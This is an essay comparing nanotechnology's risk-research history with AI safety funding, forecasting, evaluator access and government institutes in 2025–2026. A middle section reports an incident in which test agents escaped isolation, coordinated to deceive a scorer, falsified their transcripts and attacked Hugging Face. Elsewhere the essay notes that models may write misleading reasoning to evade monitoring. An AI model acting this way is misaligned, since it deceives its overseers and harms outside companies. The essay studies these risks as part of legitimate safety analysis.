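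The three other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that dangerous or transformative versions of the technology were further away. One of them, Richard Jones, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That is roughly a tenth of what the NNI received in a single year.

Interest has revived modestly since then. The Foresight Institute (2023) held a workshop to return to "the original vision of nanotechnology", in which programmable tools would make chosen chemical bonds on a large scale. Participants considered a molecular 3D printer and ways of combining self-assembly with mechanical positioning. Adam Marblestone, another of the experts who had told Open Philanthropy that the technology was distant, was one of the chairs. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* encouraged people in effective altruism, a movement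 that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, to consider working on the subject. *Nanotechnology* (Hall, 2024) introduced it to policymakers. This interest comes from people already inclined to take the idea seriously, and it falls far short of the expectations of 2000.

AI has made one of Drexler's proposed routes more plausible. His 1981 paper suggested starting with designed proteins, and computers can now design proteins not found in nature. David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won theirs for using AI to predict protein structures. But proteins are soft and work in water, unlike the stiff machinery Drexler had in mind. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out. Better protein design does not answer that objection,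 because the first hard machine would still have to be built.

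## How similar is the position of AI safety research today?

The largest difference between the two cases is that AI safety researchers have working systems to test, while the people who prepared for molecular manufacturing had none because assemblers were never built. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and some systems have already broken out of the tests meant to contain them. The institutions are more alike. AI safety research also depends on a few funders, and governments have already changed the official purpose of the institutes they set up to do it.

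The table sets the two cases side by side.

| | Nanotechnology, about 2000 to 2016 | AI safety, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Governments for social research and toxicology, private donors for molecular manufacturing | Mainly philanthropies, with some money from governments and AI companies |
| How much? | $35–42 million in most years for US social research and education together; under $1 million for the Foresight Institute in 2013 | $351 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025; £66 million a year for the British institute; $11 million for the US centre |
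| Who does the work? | University social scientists, toxicologists and a handful of advocates | Mostly technical researchers at non-profits, AI companies and government institutes |
| Did the expected technology arrive? | Nanomaterials did, assemblers did not | Much of it did, sooner than most forecasters expected |
| Is there anything to test? | Nanomaterials, but no replicators | Yes, including models that companies have not released |
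| Has anyone observed harm? | Toxic effects in laboratory studies, and none from replicators | Yes, including a break-in at an outside company |
| Who controls access? | Laboratory directors, in the case of visiting social scientists | AI companies |

### Who pays, and for whom

Private donors pay for most of the grant-funded work on AI safety, whereas they supported only the smaller of the two nanotechnology efforts. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That is roughly three times the total recorded in the NNI's education and societal category over eight years, or about twice as much after adjusting for inflation.

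Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) also covers the other donors, though many of its figures are estimates and it counts some money twice. Under its broader definition, Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025, over 70 per cent of the listed amounts, which add up to about $566 million. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to a little over half.

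Governments spend less. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US equivalent, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had $11 million in fiscal year 2026, about an eighth as much.

These totals leave out the salaries of safety researchers at AI companies. The companies have also started to pay for some outside work. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that the British institute runs. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

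Most of this money goes to people with technical skills. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient is also giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. These researchers can build and test safeguards, whereas Erik Fisher's students could only ask a chemist whether there was another way to run the experiment.

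### The forecasts were too slow

Drexler's supporters expected their technology too soon. Most forecasters of AI have recently made the opposite mistake, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

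Some of the misses were large:

- In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability. It got there in April.
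- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
- In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

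Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AI matching human abilities in general by 2030. But he also published his own failed forecasts, including one that gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The more important limitation is that most of these forecasts were about test scores and revenue. Forecasters mostly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

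Today's AI is more closely linked to the radical version of the technology than nanomaterials were to assemblers. A sceptic could still compare the two, because nanomaterials were also a real and profitable technology, and they proved little about the radical version. But better coatings were not a step towards assemblers, while more capable AI systems have come from extending the methods behind earlier ones. Todd argued in 2025 that progress came from training models on more data, training them by trial and error, giving them longer to reason, and building software that lets them act as agents. All four methods have kept working. Recent progress is therefore evidence about the next few systems, though it is weaker evidence about later ones.

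People who discounted AI company leaders' claims, as others had rightly discounted enthusiasts' claims about assemblers, judged AI badly. Vinsel's complaint about "criti-hype", in which critics repeat promoters' exaggerations as warnings, is weaker when the promoters' forecasts turn out to be roughly right. The AI company leaders still had a financial interest in making their forecasts.

### An attack that researchers could study

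In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some had impossible tasks because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe roughly this sequence:

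1. Agents looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July one of them started a message board there. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending over 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check, so the simple cheat would have worked.
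3. The agents organised large projects to fool the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.
4. On 11 July one of these projects turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents also studied how to falsify their own records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

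Researchers never had anything like this for replicators. Freitas could calculate how fast grey goo might spread, and Peterson could propose rules to prevent an accident, but neither could observe a replicator and discover that they had misunderstood it. Wijk and colleagues were able to correct a small mistake about the agents they observed. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent.

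The incident is weaker evidence about the dangers that worry safety researchers most. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, which is very different from having plans of their own for the world. The test was also partly to blame. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, cited the investigators' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit as intended, and wanted OpenAI to stop using ExploitGym. Still, a better test would only remove the reason for this particular attack. People will accidentally give AI agents other impossible tasks, and it's useful to know that hundreds of agents may respond by working together to deceive whoever is checking.

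The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

### Access on the companies' terms

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and agreed on the seven questions they would answer. It could remove any non-public information from what they published, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI twice invited them back when their first data proved inadequate. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators could not query the main model involved in the incident, which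 OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. They relied heavily on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts, including one that had been involved in the incident.

OpenAI let METR publish findings that were embarrassing to the company, so a LessWrong commenter went too far in writing that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" on the grounds that OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. But the investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Ana Viseu had a similar problem at Cornell, though unlike METR's staff, she was also on her hosts' payroll.

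The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) complains that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. This is overstated, because government institutes also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, the department responsible for it. But the institute gets early access by collaborating closely with the companies, so it too needs their cooperation.

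Toxicologists had better access to what they studied than outside AI researchers do. They could buy or make carbon nanotubes, and a manufacturer that disliked their findings could not take the material away. An outside researcher can test an AI model that is on sale, but cannot make a copy of the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which nanotechnology researchers are the best match?

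"AI safety research" covers several kinds of work, and each resembles a different group from the nanotechnology case.

People who test existing AI models are most like the toxicologists. They measure the hazards of something that companies are already making, and regulators and customers have an obvious use for the results. METR's investigation and the British institute's model tests are examples of this work. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a nanotube, can react to being tested. The ExploitGym agents planned around the scorer they expected.

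The molecular-manufacturing advocates are a better match for researchers who prepare for AI systems much more capable than today's. Coefficient has a team working on what to do if transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) arrives within a few years. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had a similar purpose when it wrote scenarios about nanofactories. Research on controlling untrustworthy AI falls somewhere between the two groups. Its main purpose is to prevent dangers from future systems, but researchers can try its methods on current ones, whereas Peterson could never try out her rules for replicators.

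The social scientists who studied nanotechnology most resemble today's researchers on AI's effects on work, politics and public opinion. The British government has announced £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is adding programmes on economics. The investigators who worked inside OpenAI also resemble the social scientists in that they were guests in someone else's laboratory. But they were there to investigate a failure, which gave them more influence than a visitor asking general questions about social responsibility.

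This sorting affects how much we can learn from the nanotechnology case. Berube's complaint that social scientists achieved very little is a poor guide to whether model testing will succeed. Nordmann's objection to reasoning from "if" to "then" still applies to work on transformative AI, although there is now much more evidence for the "if".

### Few funders

The two nanotechnology centres had no other funder to turn to when the National Science Foundation stopped paying. AI safety researchers have more possible funders, but at least three of them get money from Dustin Moskovitz. He and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. He is also contributing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, and is one of the backers of a newer one, Lightcone Commons. A research group with grants from all three might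 be relying heavily on one fortune.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its main funders included Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Having several funders is safer than having one, though two of these three now draw on Moskovitz's money.

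Smaller funders have not been very dependable. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised.

Expectations still drive much of the giving. The first reason Coefficient gives for its urgency is that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. If that belief weakened, so would the case for spending $1 billion a year, although the head of the programme considers most of the work worthwhile even if the technology takes much longer. Philanthropies can also change direction quickly. Coefficient approved a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs approval only from the person who investigated it and one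 other person. Its grants to Redwood and Epoch last two and three years, whereas the National Science Foundation's awards to the nanotechnology centres lasted five.

Money from AI companies brings a different risk, because the companies have a direct interest in the findings. Some funders have tried to stay financially independent of them. The Astralis Foundation accepts nothing from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says it will by default donate its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that its policy grants do not depend on the companies' success.

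### New names for the government institutes

In 2025 Britain and the US both removed "safety" from the names of their AI Safety Institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively. Nanotechnology officials had similarly moved social research into a budget category that did not mention society, and it became hard to tell whether anyone was still doing that research.

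In Britain, the institute's name seems to have changed more than its work. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes the renamed institute's first grant programme, worth £5 million, which covered human oversight of autonomous systems as well as misuse. The Alignment Project is also safety research, and DSIT still calls the institute's work "AI safety and security research".

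Its budget is also growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October, nearly two years' funding at the current rate, for testing new systems and developing technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with growing concern over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury makes an argument that would have been familiar to the House Science Committee in 2003: the country will get the economic benefits of AI only if it can withstand the threats, and managing the risks gives investors the confidence to build.

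The American change went further. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 per cent from the 2026 level. The stated purposes begin with faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors. CAISI would also test commercial systems for cybersecurity and chemical or biological dangers, and analyse Chinese models. Much of that is still safety work, but officials whose first duty is to help American companies win may find it awkward to publish damaging results about those companies.

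The centre's legal position is also uncertain. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Even a law might not be enough, since one provided for the American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center, which never opened.

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Nanotechnology officials spent years distancing their programme from Drexler's most ambitious ideas, whereas the US government has named its AI centre after a technology more advanced than any that exists. An Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their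 independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

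## What lessons can AI safety research draw?

The history of nanotechnology is a fairly good guide to how funders and laboratories treat people who study the dangers of a new technology, but it is little help in predicting how dangerous AI will be. A different lesson, from one well-developed comparison of the two fields, is that developers should consult more people early on, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

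### Did engagement keep nanotechnology out of trouble?

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley compared the development of nanotechnology and AI in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023 and summarised the comparison in The Conversation. In their account, nanotechnology's leaders feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, so they brought in campaigners, regulators, social scientists and others who could understand the technology's consequences without being experts in it. The results included partnerships, agreed standards and work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Maynard and Dudley think these efforts were pivotal, and call AI development "exclusionary" by comparison. They point out that the White House consulted chief executives and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

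Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, and one of the two sat on the Arizona centre's board of visitors. They know the history well, but they are partly judging their own work.

Maynard and Dudley mention protests against nanotechnology and a bombing campaign against its researchers. But consumers never rejected nanotechnology products as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food, and the question is whether engagement was the reason.

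Engagement with organisations is more likely to have corrected the promoters' claims about nanotechnology than engagement with ordinary citizens. The largest American exercise with citizens had 74 participants, and most people had barely heard of nanotechnology. *Traversing Technology Trajectories* (Klaessig, 2021) describes how regulators, companies and standards committees corrected the claims. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, treated each company's carbon nanotubes as a separate chemical and required each company to supply its own safety data. It could also limit production and require protective equipment. Standards committees that included regulators, lawyers and industry scientists dropped the words "unique" and "novel" from their definitions.

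The public may also have had little to object to, because the nanomaterials that sounded new reached people in small amounts and the one they met every day was old. Klaessig cites annual production of just over 250 tonnes for carbon nanotubes and 70 tonnes for nano-silver, against 10 million tonnes for carbon black, a nanomaterial that tyre makers have used since the 1930s.

The history of genetically modified crops suggests that early consultation has limits. French regulators at first accepted a modified maize, but the prime minister overturned the decision after farmers and consumers in several countries objected. Klaessig argues that people were reacting to actual products, and that their reaction would have been hard to measure beforehand.

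That objection matters less for AI, because people already use it. Maynard and Dudley's advice therefore applies to AI in a modified form. It is worth consulting the public about an upcoming decision, as Britain's research council did in 2008, and showing claims early to outsiders who have the power to correct them. Finding such outsiders is harder than it was for nanotechnology, because new chemicals had to get past the Environmental Protection Agency and most AI products face no equivalent requirement.

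### When promises meet regulators

Klaessig mainly examines what happens to a promise after it has attracted funding. Officials promoted nanotechnology by claiming that matter had "unique" properties at the nanoscale. This claim attracted investors, but it also gave regulators a reason to ask for more evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency had 90 days to assess a new chemical, and often did so by comparing it with similar chemicals already on sale. If nanomaterials really were unique, there might be no similar chemical, and the standard tests might miss whatever was new about them.

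The Food and Drug Administration coped better because it was used to ambitious claims. A company must test a drug in stages and needs adequate results from each stage to move to the next. The agency received 359 applications for drugs containing nanomaterials between 1970 and 2015, and those that began trials won approval slightly more often than other drugs.

Klaessig compares AI with both earlier technologies on seven points and finds that it resembles each on four. AI's promises resemble nanotechnology's because in both cases people offer a tool from one field as the solution to problems in many others. A biologist who regulates gene therapy understands both the tool and the disease, but someone who assesses an AI system for predicting toxicity has to understand the software and the toxicology, and may be expert in only one.

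Klaessig also complains that the social scientists whom the NNI funded accepted its hype instead of examining where each claim came from. The complaint is too sweeping, since McCray and Berube did examine the hype, but checking the source of each claim is useful advice for AI safety researchers. A company's claim to investors, a forecast in a grant application and a test result deserve different amounts of trust, even when all three concern the same model.

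The comparison is out of date in one respect, because many of the promises about AI that looked like hype in 2021 have since roughly come true. Klaessig's main example of AI was the driverless car, and the paper appeared before chatbots became popular.

### Is AI risk another case of speculative ethics?

Critics have already accused people who warn about AI of "criti-hype". Shelley-Egan and De Jong also apply their warning about novelty and speculation to new technologies in general, including AI.

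Nordmann judged speculative ethics by whether the writer had slipped from "if" to "then". One current argument is that if AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems, progress may become too fast for people to supervise, so governments should limit its speed now. The premise that AI systems speed up this work was pure supposition in 2007.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has now measured this inside the company. According to Anthropic's own summary of the findings, in a letter from White (2026) to a British parliamentary committee, its models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration comes from using AI to do the research.

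This is good evidence for the first step and much weaker evidence for the second. Progress on well-specified tasks could double while people kept adequate control, and tasks that are hard to specify may improve more slowly. Nordmann's critics could fairly say that the "if" is now a subject for research, though Nordmann could reply that the "then" still needs its own argument.

The criti-hype charge also concerns money. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public at a valuation that may exceed $2 trillion, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). A company in that position can benefit when people hear that its models are extraordinarily powerful. But according to the same report, Anthropic is under pressure to assure investors that safety problems will not disrupt the sale, so frightening findings could also cost it money. A financial motive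 for claiming that its models are powerful is a reason to check the claim, but doesn't show that it is false.

The charge is fair against a writer who repeats a company's forecast without checking it, but much weaker against people who test models or read their transcripts. Unfortunately, readers cannot fully check METR's work, largely because of its position as a guest.

### Limits of a single case

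Five practical inferences seem reasonable, but they all come from one case. People looking for a warning pick nanotechnology because they already know that its social research faded. Anyone who studies only fields that declined will attribute the decline to some factors that were also present in fields that survived. Most of the evidence also comes from two centres and one funder, so the inferences are hardly independent.

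AI safety research also has different funders, and AI has advanced far more than molecular manufacturing did. The inferences work best as questions to ask before awarding or accepting a grant.

### Money tied to a name

Nanotechnology kept making money after its name lost its appeal. *NNI at 20 years*, a retrospective on the National Science Foundation's website, puts worldwide revenue from products that need nanotechnology to be competitive at about $3 trillion in 2020, though that definition is generous. Forecasters in 2007 and 2008 had expected about that much by 2015. The word itself, however, seems to have "slipped out of ordinary conversation", as the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts it. A centre for the study of nanotechnology and society needed the word to stay important in a way that a company selling better coatings did not.

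The term "AI safety" is more likely to fall out of use soon than "AI" is. The British and American governments have already dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

The genome programme is a counterexample, because it was named after a single project but outlasted that project with a reserved share of the budget. So a programme's name may matter less than whether anyone has to ask for its funding again. The name also helps to raise the initial funding.

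A funder who took this seriously would define grants by a lasting problem, such as how people can check the work of automated systems, and would make them longer. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research is worth more than $70 million over two years. Five years at the same rate would commit over $175 million, and the funder could not move the extra $105 million if something more urgent came up. Researchers who dropped the fashionable name would probably find it harder to recruit people and get politicians' attention.

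### Methods that can move

Erik Fisher's questions for laboratory researchers could also be used in synthetic biology because they were about decisions, whereas Christine Peterson's safety rules depended on one design of machine. Klaessig gives another example of a reusable method, in which Arizona researchers interviewed 19 people in the construction industry and learned that building codes would strongly affect whether builders adopted nanomaterials. The same kind of interview would be useful for almost any new building product.

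An AI safety method can depend on a feature of current systems without anyone noticing. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on transcripts, and many safety tests rely on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, or learn to write misleading reasoning, those methods will be much less useful. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether models scheme against their developers, is now examining at OpenAI whether the reasoning behind scheming would be detectable.

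A funder could ask applicants to try each method on models from at least two developers, preferably models built in different ways. That would roughly double the computing and the negotiations over access, and would slow work that may be urgent.

An idea can last without being useful, though. Responsible innovation spread across many fields partly because it was vague enough to fit them all. A technique that works on only one dangerous model may be worth more than a framework that survives for 30 years, so it would be a mistake to fund only portable research.

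### Hazards that are easy to measure

The history of nanotechnology only partly supports the fear some people have that research on AI's immediate, measurable hazards will take funding from research on its wider effects on society. The growth of toxicology took little from social scientists' existing funding. The clearer danger came later, when the two kinds of research shared a budget category that hid how much each received.

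Far more money already goes to testing AI models than to studying AI's social effects. METR, which tests models and investigates incidents, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is nearly three times what the National Science Foundation gave the two nanotechnology centres in total, before adjusting for inflation. The British government's programme on how AI will change jobs gets £10 million a year.

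That may be the right priority, because AI agents have broken into a real company, while many of the wider effects on work and politics are still uncertain. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who had worked on nanotechnology and regretted spending too much time on the "ology" and too little on finding out what people really had to worry about. The campaigner thought this had lost them ten years.

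The easiest precaution is to publish separate figures for model testing, research on future systems and research on society, though this would take some staff time and cause arguments about classification. A stronger precaution is to reserve a share of funding for research on society. Five per cent of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 would be at least $50 million. If good proposals were scarce, however, the funder would have to pay for weak social research while turning away strong technical work.

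### Guests in the laboratory

Ana Viseu's employers at Cornell liked having a social scientist as long as she did not disturb them. In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies began admitting outsiders on much better terms, but still decide what those outsiders can see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Six people received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance.

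A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms for those two assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more details of Apollo's terms.

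| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can keep unpublished | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture and similar categories | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
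| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether METR thinks a removal was justified | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused | How removals and refusals limit the conclusions |

METR's position at Anthropic meets several of the conditions Viseu wanted. METR sends a team instead of one person, and its funding comes from outside Anthropic. OpenAI offers less. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

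These terms were contested. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. One proposal would have banned evaluators from working at two companies at once, forcing METR to choose between them. Anthropic still has the right to approve reports by firms new to the work.

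The first big test of Anthropic's terms was METR's report of 5 November on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. So categories that sound narrow can cover most of what a reader would need. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on four companies, said that, except where noted, no removal was important to its conclusions.

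When the British committee asked for the full version of the November report, White refused on Anthropic's behalf and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The elected committee therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that Anthropic showed it everything relevant.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies. The October terms partly address these criticisms, since a company that gives up its veto loses something valuable, but they don't address Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's authority. Rules like those that bar accountants from auditing people they have lived with or dated would make evaluators more independent, but would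 also exclude some of the few people with the right skills.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the best argument for accepting an imperfect invitation. It points out that the Hugging Face attack arose well before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model, so people who waited for a finished product would have missed it. But Apollo has also discovered the weakness of its position. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that two person-years of work (six people for four months) could not produce a definite finding.

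Before starting work inside a company, researchers should get written rights to publish, to describe what the company refused and to stay for a fixed period. They should also be willing to leave, although this will mean fewer invitations. Funders can pay these researchers' salaries and support other groups that work only with public models, so that the whole field does not depend on companies' invitations. Only a law could give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw. Governments would then have to hire people able to protect the secrets they saw, and companies would face a greater risk of leaks.

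### Saying in advance what would count

Zyvex called molecular manufacturing "almost certain" within 20 years but did not say what people should conclude if no one had achieved it by 2005 or 2010. Supporters could always blame slow progress on a lack of money, and because this was partly true, the forecast was harder to test.

Klaessig recommends David Collingridge's approach to controlling technology. Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change once they are obvious. He advised making decisions in reversible steps and stating the experts' reasons in a form that evidence could prove wrong. Drug trials work roughly this way, in that a company says what result it expects, and a bad result stops the drug before millions of people take it.

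A safety group might write down that it expects AI to keep accelerating AI research. It could then name a date and a result that would make it less confident, such as progress returning to its pre-October 2025 rate for a full year. It should also say what would make it more worried, because most AI forecasters have recently underestimated progress. Funders could attach this statement to each large grant and reread it before renewing.

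This would take perhaps a few weeks of work per grant. The larger difficulty is that a group might have to report evidence against the importance of its own work. A small chance of catastrophe may justify the work whatever the latest results are, but a group that relies on this argument should say so and defend its estimate of the chance. It shouldn't cite forecasts of rapid progress while progress is rapid, then switch to the size of the stakes when progress slows.

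Funders could also stop too soon. A slow year might only be a pause, and a funder who closed a research group in response could not quickly rebuild it. It would be safer to review the programme and make smaller commitments after one bad result, and to end it only after several. Even this depends on measurements that outsiders can check, but AI companies currently hold the most informative evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development.
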